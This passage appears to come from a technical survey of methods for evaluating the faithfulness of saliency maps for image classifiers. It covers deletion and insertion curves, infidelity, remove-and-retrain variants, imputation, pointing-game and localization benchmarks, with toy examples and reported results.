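For the image (4, 2, 1, 0.1), the shares are 76%, 19%, 5% and 0.05%. For a logit of 2.9, the expected deletion area is 0.57 when pixels are removed from brightest to darkest and 1.45 when they are removed in random order. Removing by brightness gave a lower area of 0.29 in the example because the weights there favored that order more than average.

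The formula works for other replacement values if we substitute x_i − b_i for x_i, where b_i is the replacement value, and condition on the total drop in score. The best model-blind map shows how far each pixel is from its replacement value. This is a brightness map if the replacement is black, and a map of unusual colours if it is the mean colour. If the replacement is a blurred copy, the map is the difference between the image and its blur, which is large along edges and in textured areas. An edge map is therefore a natural baseline for any blurring test, including the one by Binder and colleagues in which guided backpropagation did well.

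A trained deep network has neither random weights nor a linear response, so the size of this advantage on real classifiers has to be measured. This is easy, because the control map can be computed from only the image and the replacement value.

### Testing the values as well as the order

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only the ranking of the pixels, so squaring every value of a positive map would not change its score on any of them. Sensitivity-n and infidelity also test whether the values are right.

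Ancona and colleagues defined Sensitivity-n in 2018. A map R satisfies it if, for every set A of n pixels,

Σ R_i over the pixels in A = S(x) − S(x with the pixels in A set to zero)

When n is the total number of pixels, this is the completeness property with a zero baseline. Maps of deep networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly for smaller n, so evaluators draw many random sets of n pixels and correlate its two sides.

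In the four-pixel model, removing the pixels one at a time lowers the logit by 4, −2, 1 and −0.1. These drops equal the gradient × input values, so that map has a correlation of 1 with them. The correlation is 0.82 for the plain gradient and 0.62 for the brightness map. In a linear model, the correlations are the same when two or three pixels are removed together. An evaluator who saw only the 0.62 might well think brightness is a decent explanation.

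Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the map's prediction with the actual change for a random disturbance I of the image. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, state it as

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

where φ is the map. Lower is better. Multiplying φ by the size of the disturbance makes sense only if φ is a slope, that is, a change in score per unit of pixel value.

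Suppose the perturbation I sets one randomly chosen pixel to zero. The plain gradient predicts every change correctly, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient × input predicts a drop of 4 × 4 = 16 for pixel 1, where the real drop is 4, and its infidelity is 37. Deletion ranks the two maps the other way round, with −0.94 for gradient × input and −0.33 for the plain gradient (averaged over the ways of breaking the gradient's ties). Both results are valid. Gradient × input is already in units of the score, so a benchmark that computes infidelity without first dividing the map by the pixel values penalises it for its units. Dividing would bring its infidelity to 0.

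Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar disagreement between infidelity and two metrics for text. One measures the drop in score from deleting the selected words, and the other measures the drop from keeping only those words. For each pair of metrics, they find cases where the two give better scores to opposite explanations of the same output. They argue that each metric rests on a different claim about what an explanation means, so evaluators have to justify their choice of metric. The four-pixel example supports this argument, since an explanation that gives slopes makes a different claim from one that gives contributions.

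### What stands in for a removed pixel

A photograph with black squares is off-distribution for most classifiers, meaning it is unlike their training images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer, so it can ignore a patch entirely by giving it no weight in the calculations that combine patches. They compared this method, which they call attention masking, with three replacement values: the lowest intensity in each image, and a "black" and a "white" set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, far outside the range of the scans. The table gives deletion areas for the probability, averaged over the three classes.

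| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout traces how patches influence one another through the layers and weights that influence by the gradient. The best map beat the random order by 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM did worse than random with black patches.

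The scores for black are all close to one third. A network that gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan would average exactly one third over the three classes, so plausibly a few black patches, wherever they were, made the network stop responding to the rest of the scan.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement changes the ranking of methods, but their results only partly support this. The same two methods lead under all four replacements, and the differences between those two are well inside the confidence intervals, on a test set of only 116 scans. The choice of replacement does affect whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. The researchers prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, but clear separation does not prove that a test is valid. A better reason to prefer it is that it adds no false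 content to the image, although an input with only some of the patches may still be unlike those the network was trained on.

The replacement value can also favour a map whose baseline matches it. In the four-pixel model, replacing pixels with 1 instead of 0 gives gradient × input an area of 0.06 and integrated gradients from the baseline (1, 1, 1, 1) an area of −0.16, so integrated gradients wins. With zeros, gradient × input won, with an area of −0.94 against −0.66. Each map is the best possible one for its own baseline, so the test rewards agreement between the map and the replacement value and does not show which baseline is right.

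Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers all call the test "deletion". For example, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with those from a heavily blurred copy of the image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had ruled out blurring for deletion.

Other researchers try to make the damaged images more like the network's training data, either by filling the gaps with estimates from neighbouring pixels or by retraining the network on damaged images.

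### Patch size, order and class

Removing larger patches hides differences between maps. If the program removes the four pixels as two patches, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, gradient × input and brightness both rank the left patch first and get the same deletion area, 1.18, against 1.45 for a random order. Very small patches cause a different problem. Petsiuk and colleagues note that masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to the image cause large changes in the score. Their own masks are smooth to avoid this, but their deletion test still removes pixels in whatever pattern the map's ranking produces.

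According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because secondary information around the object helps when the image starts out black. ImageNet scores in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fit this pattern. RISE, whose maps are smooth, scored 0.50 on insertion against 0.28 for ε-LRP. On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.044 against 0.014 for ε-LRP.

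*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion on the grounds that it tests the network close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. But deletion stays close to the original only in the first part of the curve, because it ends with a blank image. The argument better supports stopping early, as Samek and colleagues did at 15.7%. Poolpol and colleagues also report the area over the first 30% of removals, and on that measure gradient attention rollout does slightly better than Grad-CAM.

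In a linear model, insertion adds nothing to deletion if both use the same replacement value, because the two scores add up to the same total at each step, and so do the areas. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, claim that the two areas always add up to 1 when the replacement is the same. But their formula for deletion keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the lowest-ranked ones, the opposite of what their text describes. This formula gives the insertion curve in reverse, so the two necessarily match.

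With ordinary deletion, the claim fails whenever pixels can substitute for each other. Take a network that outputs the larger of two pixels, and an input of (1, 1). Deleting one pixel leaves the output at 1, and inserting one pixel is enough to reach 1, so the areas under the deletion and insertion curves are both 0.75. A dog with two visible ears may be a similar case, where one ear is enough to identify the animal. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) distinguish pixels to which the output is sensitive from pixels that are sufficient to preserve it.

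Another test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the score should then stay high for longer if the map is good. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) measured how a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet changed in both orders. Their own method was narrowly better than a rival called TIS when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first (0.171 against 0.173, where lower is better), but TIS was clearly better when they removed the lowest-ranked first (0.722 against 0.695, where higher is better).

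Deletion and insertion scores depend on whether the class is the network's prediction or the true label, which differ whenever the network is wrong. Schinagl and colleagues report scores for both. For every method on that transformer, using the true label lowered both scores, which is better for deletion but worse for insertion. As with VGG-16, the cause is probably the lower starting probability.

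Maps also differ in whether they are specific to a class. Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three diagnoses to remove the information about class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, while the transformer's own attention weights, which involve no class, scored 0.407. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from access to the class. But they also switched to absolute gradients when averaging, so part of the increase may come from discarding the signs, as in the four-pixel model.

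### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they have no single class score. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu et al., 2026) instead uses the average log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 100. The rescaling matters because a model can guess many of the words in a caption without seeing the image.

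They tested their own method, which adds up the direct contributions of image patches to each word, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 captioned images. After they deleted the top 5% of pixels, the score was 71.0 for their map, 76.4 for a version of LRP adapted to transformers and 86.2 for Grad-CAM. After 30%, the scores were 50.3, 52.9 and 78.3. Their method had a less clear advantage on insertion. With 30% of the pixels restored, it scored 45.2 and the LRP version 45.7, and on a second dataset it scored lower, 35.9 to 39.7.

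On that second dataset, every method had a negative insertion score at 5%, ranging from −2.7 to −11.8. Showing the model the pixels ranked most important made its answer less likely than showing it nothing. The effect of scattered fragments on a blank canvas is a more plausible explanation than a fault in all seven maps. The comparison didn't include a random pixel order, so it's unclear how much of the drop under deletion comes from removing any pixels, regardless of rank.

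### Maps trained to score well

Two methods from 2026 optimise deletion and insertion directly. Both train a second network, the explainer, to produce a map that scores well on a fixed classifier. If the two metrics measured faithfulness, this would be the best way to make a faithful map.

Sorting is an obstacle to training because it gives no useful gradient. A small change in a pixel's value has no effect until the pixel overtakes another. Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, replaces the sort with a soft version. It compares each region's saliency with a series of evenly spaced target ranks, adds random noise, and rescales the resulting table until each row and column adds up to 1. Each entry then measures how strongly a region belongs at a given rank. Summing the first k rows gives a soft mask of the top k regions, through which the training signal can reach the explainer. The method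 trains on regions rather than pixels because an explainer that controlled single pixels could exploit quirks of the classifier.

Møller and colleagues avoid the full ranking in their method, Ra-NEM. For each training image they draw a random number k, add noise to the map, keep the k pixels with the highest values and replace the others. They then adjust the explainer so that the classifier still assigns a high probability to its original answer. Averaged over many values of k, this amounts to maximising the insertion area.

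Both methods score well. On the transformer, AHA got 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, against 0.186 and 0.554 for integrated gradients. With three extra training steps on the test image, it reached 0.122 and 0.649. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM's insertion score exceeded its deletion score by 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. But it came only fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE, so training for a metric does not guarantee the best score on it.

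These scores mostly show that the optimisation worked, so they are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. Møller and colleagues report that their method also scores best when they change the replacement value, but they tested noise, zeros and blur, the kinds of replacement they had used in training. Schinagl and colleagues also used two other metrics, and AHA came first on one that fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels and second on one that takes the size of the values into account. Both metrics are still removal tests, so they confirm that the ranking is good for removal.

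An experiment by Schinagl and colleagues shows that a high score may be weak evidence that a map explains a particular network. They took an explainer trained for one vision transformer and used its maps to explain another, which cuts images into patches of a different size. On correctly classified images, the borrowed maps scored 0.650 on the difference between insertion and deletion, 91% of the 0.715 scored by the explainer trained for the right network. A rival method that optimises a separate map for every image, using the right network, scored only 0.624.

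Schinagl and colleagues suggest that accurate networks rely on similar evidence, so a map borrowed from another network could be largely correct. This may be part of the explanation. However, Trędowicz and colleagues searched for the smallest region that preserves a network's output and found that different architectures often needed different regions. Either way, the score does not distinguish the evidence this network uses from evidence that is useful to image classifiers in general.

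Schinagl and colleagues planted a fault in the classifier by training it further on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognised all sunglasses pictures that had the circle. The explainer had learned from the original classifier, and its maps for the altered one highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The maps shifted to the circle only after several extra steps of optimisation on the altered classifier.

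The explainer in AHA takes the image and the class name as input, but not the classifier. Randomizing the classifier's weights would therefore not change the map until the explainer was retrained. On the parameter randomization test, a map made without the extra steps would do as badly as the output of an edge detector.

Ra-NEM's explainer uses the classifier's internal layers, and the correlation between its maps before and after randomization was 0.051. Møller and colleagues take this as a sign that the method has not simply learned to outline the object. But an explainer that had learned to outline objects from those layers would also pass the test, because randomizing the layers would turn its maps into nonsense too.

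A better control would be to train the same explainer on several other classifiers and score its maps on the classifier being explained. Only the amount by which the real explainer beats that control is evidence about the classifier. For methods that are not trained, the equivalent control is a map computed without the model and suited to how pixels are replaced, such as a brightness map when they are replaced with black or an edge map when they are blurred.

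## Removing pixels and retraining the network

Deletion tests score a network on images unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by training a new network on images damaged in the same way, a procedure called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). If a saliency method identifies the evidence for the class, a network trained without that evidence should be inaccurate.

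### The procedure

1. Train a network and draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random weights, on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the saliency method.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds, by species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They also tried the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but this barely distinguished the methods. The two versions together required 540 modified datasets and 2,700 training runs, five per dataset.

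Removing pixels at random shows why they thought retraining was worth the extra computation. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held much of the information needed for classification, and most of the original network's drop came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

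### Which methods beat random removal

The table gives the new networks' accuracy (%) with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
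| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of the gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and at this level worse than the edge detector too. Hooker and colleagues write that the three did worse than random removal at every level, but in their results guided backpropagation did better at 10%, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Food-101, a new network still reached 83.14% accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed in the order given by SmoothGrad on the gradient, almost the same as with intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random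 removal on all three datasets.

Some of the poor results come from ranking pixels by their signed values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic maps before ranking, which orders the pixels the same way as taking absolute values, all three did slightly better than random. A signed ranking removes the most negative pixels last. Large negative gradients often lie on the object, next to large positive ones, so the last remaining tenth of the pixels may show the object quite well.

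### Two copies of the same evidence

Redundant pixels can make a correct map score badly. Suppose an image has three pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 are both 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and pixel 3 is 0 or 1 at random. Cats and dogs are equally common, and the original network uses only pixel 1. Removing a pixel means setting it to its mean, 0.5.

| Order of removal | Original network, one pixel removed | Original network, two removed | Retrained network, one removed | Retrained network, two removed |
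|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 are equally correct, because the original network ignores pixels 2 and 3. But after retraining, 1, 3, 2 scores the same as 3, 2, 1, even though 3, 2, 1 puts the only pixel the original network used last. This happens because the new network learns to use pixel 2 when pixel 1 is missing.

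Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is gone. They recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop can show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original network used. Near-copies are common in photographs. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89.

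### The information in the data

What retraining measures is how much information about the class remains in the damaged images. An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to validate ROAR shows how far this can be from what the original network used. They generated examples with 16 features:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

The label depends on whether the signal z is positive. The noise η is shared by all the features, while ε is separate noise for each one. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features carry the signal. The researchers fitted a linear classifier and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the four informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining had given a good score to a completely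 wrong ranking.

But the original classifier did use those 12 features. Working out the least-squares solution gives weights proportional to

a − d × (a · d) / (d · d + 0.01)

For a signal-free feature, the first term is zero, but the second almost never is. The classifier uses these features to cancel the shared noise η, so removing them brings the noise back. A retrained classifier can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. Both results are correct, but the fall in accuracy without retraining shows what the original classifier used, while the level curve with retraining shows what information remains in the data.

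Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. This is plausible for accurate networks, but it assumes that a network uses whatever is useful. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for saliency maps, describes ROAR more cautiously, as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguish regions that matter to one fixed classifier from regions that could matter to any classifier.

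### Learning the label from the hole

A second flaw of retraining is that the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose each image is a row of four pixels, three dark (value 0) and one bright (value 1), and the task is to say whether the bright pixel is in the left or right half. A good map marks the bright pixel, and ROAR replaces it with the mean, 0.25. That value occurs nowhere else, so the new network can find the replaced pixel and answer correctly every time. Because accuracy doesn't drop, the map fails completely by ROAR's standard.

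If the replacement value is 0, the removed pixel looks like the others, so all the images become identical and accuracy falls to 50%, as it should for a good map. Removing one pixel at random would leave accuracy at 87.5%, because the bright pixel remains three times out of four.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage and describe it with mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the damaged image. Then

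I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the quantity the test should measure, which is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class when the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the damaged image, and it cancels the second term if the mask can't be inferred from that image.

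In the four-pixel row, the mask alone reveals the class, which is one bit of information. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit when the replacement value is 0.25, and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits when it is 0.

To measure how much class information real masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to tell which pixels had been replaced by a fixed value, and it made almost no mistakes.

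Leakage may also explain why so many methods did worse than the random control, since the positions of randomly removed pixels contain no information about the class. In the version of ROAR that later researchers describe, each map is computed for the class the first network predicted, so the positions of the removed pixels can give the retrained network information about that prediction.

### Filling the holes

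Rong and colleagues propose noisy linear imputation, a replacement that is harder to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the program solves their equations together. Suppose p and q are removed pixels side by side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.2 to p and 0.6 to q. Then p = 0.2 + q/6 and q = 0.6 + p/6, which gives p ≈ 0.31 and q ≈ 0.65. The program then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a network can't use exact averages to recognise removed pixels.

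They tested this on eight kinds of map: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They ranked the maps once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With a fixed replacement value and retraining, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four integrated gradients maps in one order and the best in the other. The table gives the rank correlations between the different ways of ranking the maps. The Food-101 figures come from the paper's appendix.

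| Comparison | CIFAR-10, fixed value | CIFAR-10, imputation | Food-101, fixed value | Food-101, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retraining against no retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retraining against no retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

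Imputation made the rankings nearly the same with and without retraining, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and called their method Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings is weaker. On Food-101, without retraining, imputation lowered the agreement between the two removal orders from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. That is reasonable, but it also makes agreement a poor measure of whether a test is right.

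Skipping the retraining also lets ROAD score the network that the maps are supposed to explain.

### Why blurry maps win

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods scattered their removals over the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, since revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo show that this difference can decide the result even if the map doesn't depend on the network. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with two controls that didn't use the network. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

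| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When a network loses scattered pixels, it can still use their neighbours, but removing a rectangle removes the neighbours too. Removing a rectangle covering 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy about as much as the best methods did in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, although on a different set of bird photographs. A saliency method whose maps form solid patches should therefore have to beat random patches as well as random pixels.

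Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps with a Gaussian filter before ranking the pixels. Blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads each large value over its neighbours had nearly the same effect. Across the unblurred maps, the total difference between neighbouring values explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

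Neither filter uses the network, so by the data processing inequality, the filtered map can't contain more information about the network than the original. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score alone is not evidence of a more informative map. They are right, though blurring could still make a noisy map's information easier to use when ranking pixels. The rectangle is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it contains no information about the network.

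*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an earlier sign of this. Its saliency method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR but matched it after the researchers smoothed the maps.

### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels. Suppose an image of one class differs from an image of another by 1 at the first pixel and 2 at the second. A map that scores the two pixels (1, 2) matches the difference better than one that scores them (2, 1). But the classes stay distinguishable until both pixels are removed, so ROAR scores the maps equally. The result also depends on the coordinates. If the axes were rotated so that the whole difference lay along one of them, removing that coordinate alone would make the classes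 indistinguishable.

Their alternative treats the map as a direction and subtracts it from the image in increasing amounts. This leaves traces of the map that a new network could learn from, so they add slight noise and clean the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They then retrain and, for each strength of subtraction, count the images that the new networks misclassify at that strength or any weaker one. The count is cumulative because an image pushed far enough can become recognisable again.

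In a test with 64 features and two classes, the researchers mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while with GOAR, accuracy fell more for the less noisy directions. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method did worse than random on ROAR and ROAD, but GOAR distinguished between them. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored best on GOAR, although SmoothGrad had been among the worst on ROAR. Without the diffusion step, all the methods scored below random on GOAR too.

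GOAR seems better suited to gradients than to maps of contributions, such as integrated gradients. A gradient is a direction in which to move an image, so subtracting it makes sense, while subtracting a map of contributions has no obvious meaning. This may be part of why gradients score well on GOAR. Park and colleagues accept removing pixels when the aim is to rank them, which is how people mostly use saliency maps. GOAR also still retrains the network, so it still measures information in the data.

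### Training once on random holes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses less computation by training the original classifier a little further, before the test, on images with randomly placed holes that cover up to a fraction β of the pixels. The holes don't depend on any saliency map, so the network can't learn to associate their shape with a class, and it needs this extra training only once to evaluate every method. An earlier test, Eval-X, also used a substitute network trained on random masks.

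At test time, the program takes the s highest-ranked pixels of an image with n pixels and removes a random share of them,

α⁺ = min(α, βn / s)

where α is the share the experimenter wants to remove. The cap ensures that no test image loses more pixels than the training images did. For a 224 × 224 image with β = 0.1, for example, the limit is about 5,000 pixels. If the experimenter asks for half of the top 25,088 pixels, the formula cuts the share to a fifth. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy, and a second score removes low-ranked pixels in the same way.

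Zheng, Shirani and colleagues checked this by adding increasing amounts of randomness to a good saliency method, so they knew how the resulting versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. The ordinary test, without the extra training, sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

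The cap limits how many pixels are removed but not where they are. If the map's top 10% forms a compact patch and α is one half, the program removes only 5% of the image, well within the limit. But it removes half of the patch, whereas the pixels removed in training were spread over the whole image and never covered more than a tenth of it. The test image is therefore still unlike the training images, and more so for compact maps than for scattered ones. Removing random rectangles as well as random pixels during training would reduce the difference.

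The extra training also changes the network. The new network starts from the original weights, so it is closer to the original than one trained from scratch, but it may learn to rely on more of the image because any part could be missing during training. Comparing the two networks' class scores on intact images would reveal a large change, but networks with the same scores can still rely on different pixels.

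## Comparing maps with a known answer

Unlike removal tests, some tests compare a map with a prior answer about which pixels are the right ones. In some of these, a person has outlined the object in each photograph, and a map scores well if it falls inside the outline. In others, the experimenter builds the images or the network so that certain pixels cannot affect the class score, or matter less than others, and a map scores badly if it marks them as important.

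### Pointing at the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. Given a photograph and a class that appears in it, the test finds the highest point on the saliency map for that class. The point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

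They used two photo collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO. The "difficult" images are those where objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The control always pointed at the centre of the image. The table gives the accuracy (%) for GoogleNet, one of their three networks.

| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
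|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image (no network used) | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| DeconvNet, improved version | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

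On the full VOC set, the improved version of DeconvNet, which is probably guided backpropagation, beat the baseline of always pointing at the centre by less than five percentage points. With another of the three networks, an improved version of AlexNet, LRP scored 68.1%, which is worse than that baseline. A score of 75% on VOC is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The difficult images separate the methods more clearly because fewer of their objects are in the middle.

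Zhang and colleagues introduced the contrastive method. To explain the output "elephant", they add an artificial "not elephant" output with the same weights but reversed signs, then subtract its map from the "elephant" map. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary excitation map for "elephant" also covered the zebra, while the contrastive map mostly marked the elephant. This fits the finding of Sixt and colleagues that backward passes without negative terms tend to lose information about the class.

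In two of the misses, the network's map for "sink" peaked on the faucet and its map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues call these failures of the network's attention, because the objects usually appear together. But if the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful even though it counted as a miss. The pointing game measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only to the extent that the network uses the object itself.

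### Overlap and the centred blob

Another approach compares the whole map with a box or mask drawn by a person. For a box, the program keeps the pixels above some threshold and draws the tightest box around them. It then divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives the intersection over union. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which is the score for two equal squares when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

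Pointing and overlap can rank the same maps in opposite orders. When Zhang and colleagues drew boxes for ImageNet photographs, the boxes from contrastive maps had too little overlap on 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for ordinary excitation maps. Contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but makes the box too small.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, measured how much of an overlap score comes from where objects usually appear in images. Weakly supervised localization means training a network only on class labels and then using its maps to find the objects. Their control was a round blob at the centre of every image. Thresholding the blob gives a disc, so the control amounts to drawing the same central box on every image.

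For ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200, the table gives the percentage of images that pass at the best threshold. OpenImages has masks instead of boxes, so its score is the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the program marks.

| Source of the map | ImageNet | CUB-200 | OpenImages |
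|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob (no network used) | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM (2016) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on 5 to 10 outlined images per class | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The later methods had reported large gains over CAM, but most of these disappeared when Choe and colleagues gave every method the same tuning data and its own best threshold. On the birds, 66% of the versions they trained with randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob. An extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), used stricter scoring, averaging over three pass marks for boxes and using masks for the birds. The blob still reached more than three quarters of CAM's score on each dataset.

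Choe and colleagues also explain why a map can show the evidence for a class perfectly and still fail to outline the object. Suppose that a patch showing a duck's head makes "duck" 90% likely, a patch of water 60%, and a patch showing its feet 40%, since the feet rarely appear in duck photographs. A map of these probabilities represents the evidence exactly, but any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold outlines the duck. They prove that a threshold can outline the object only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

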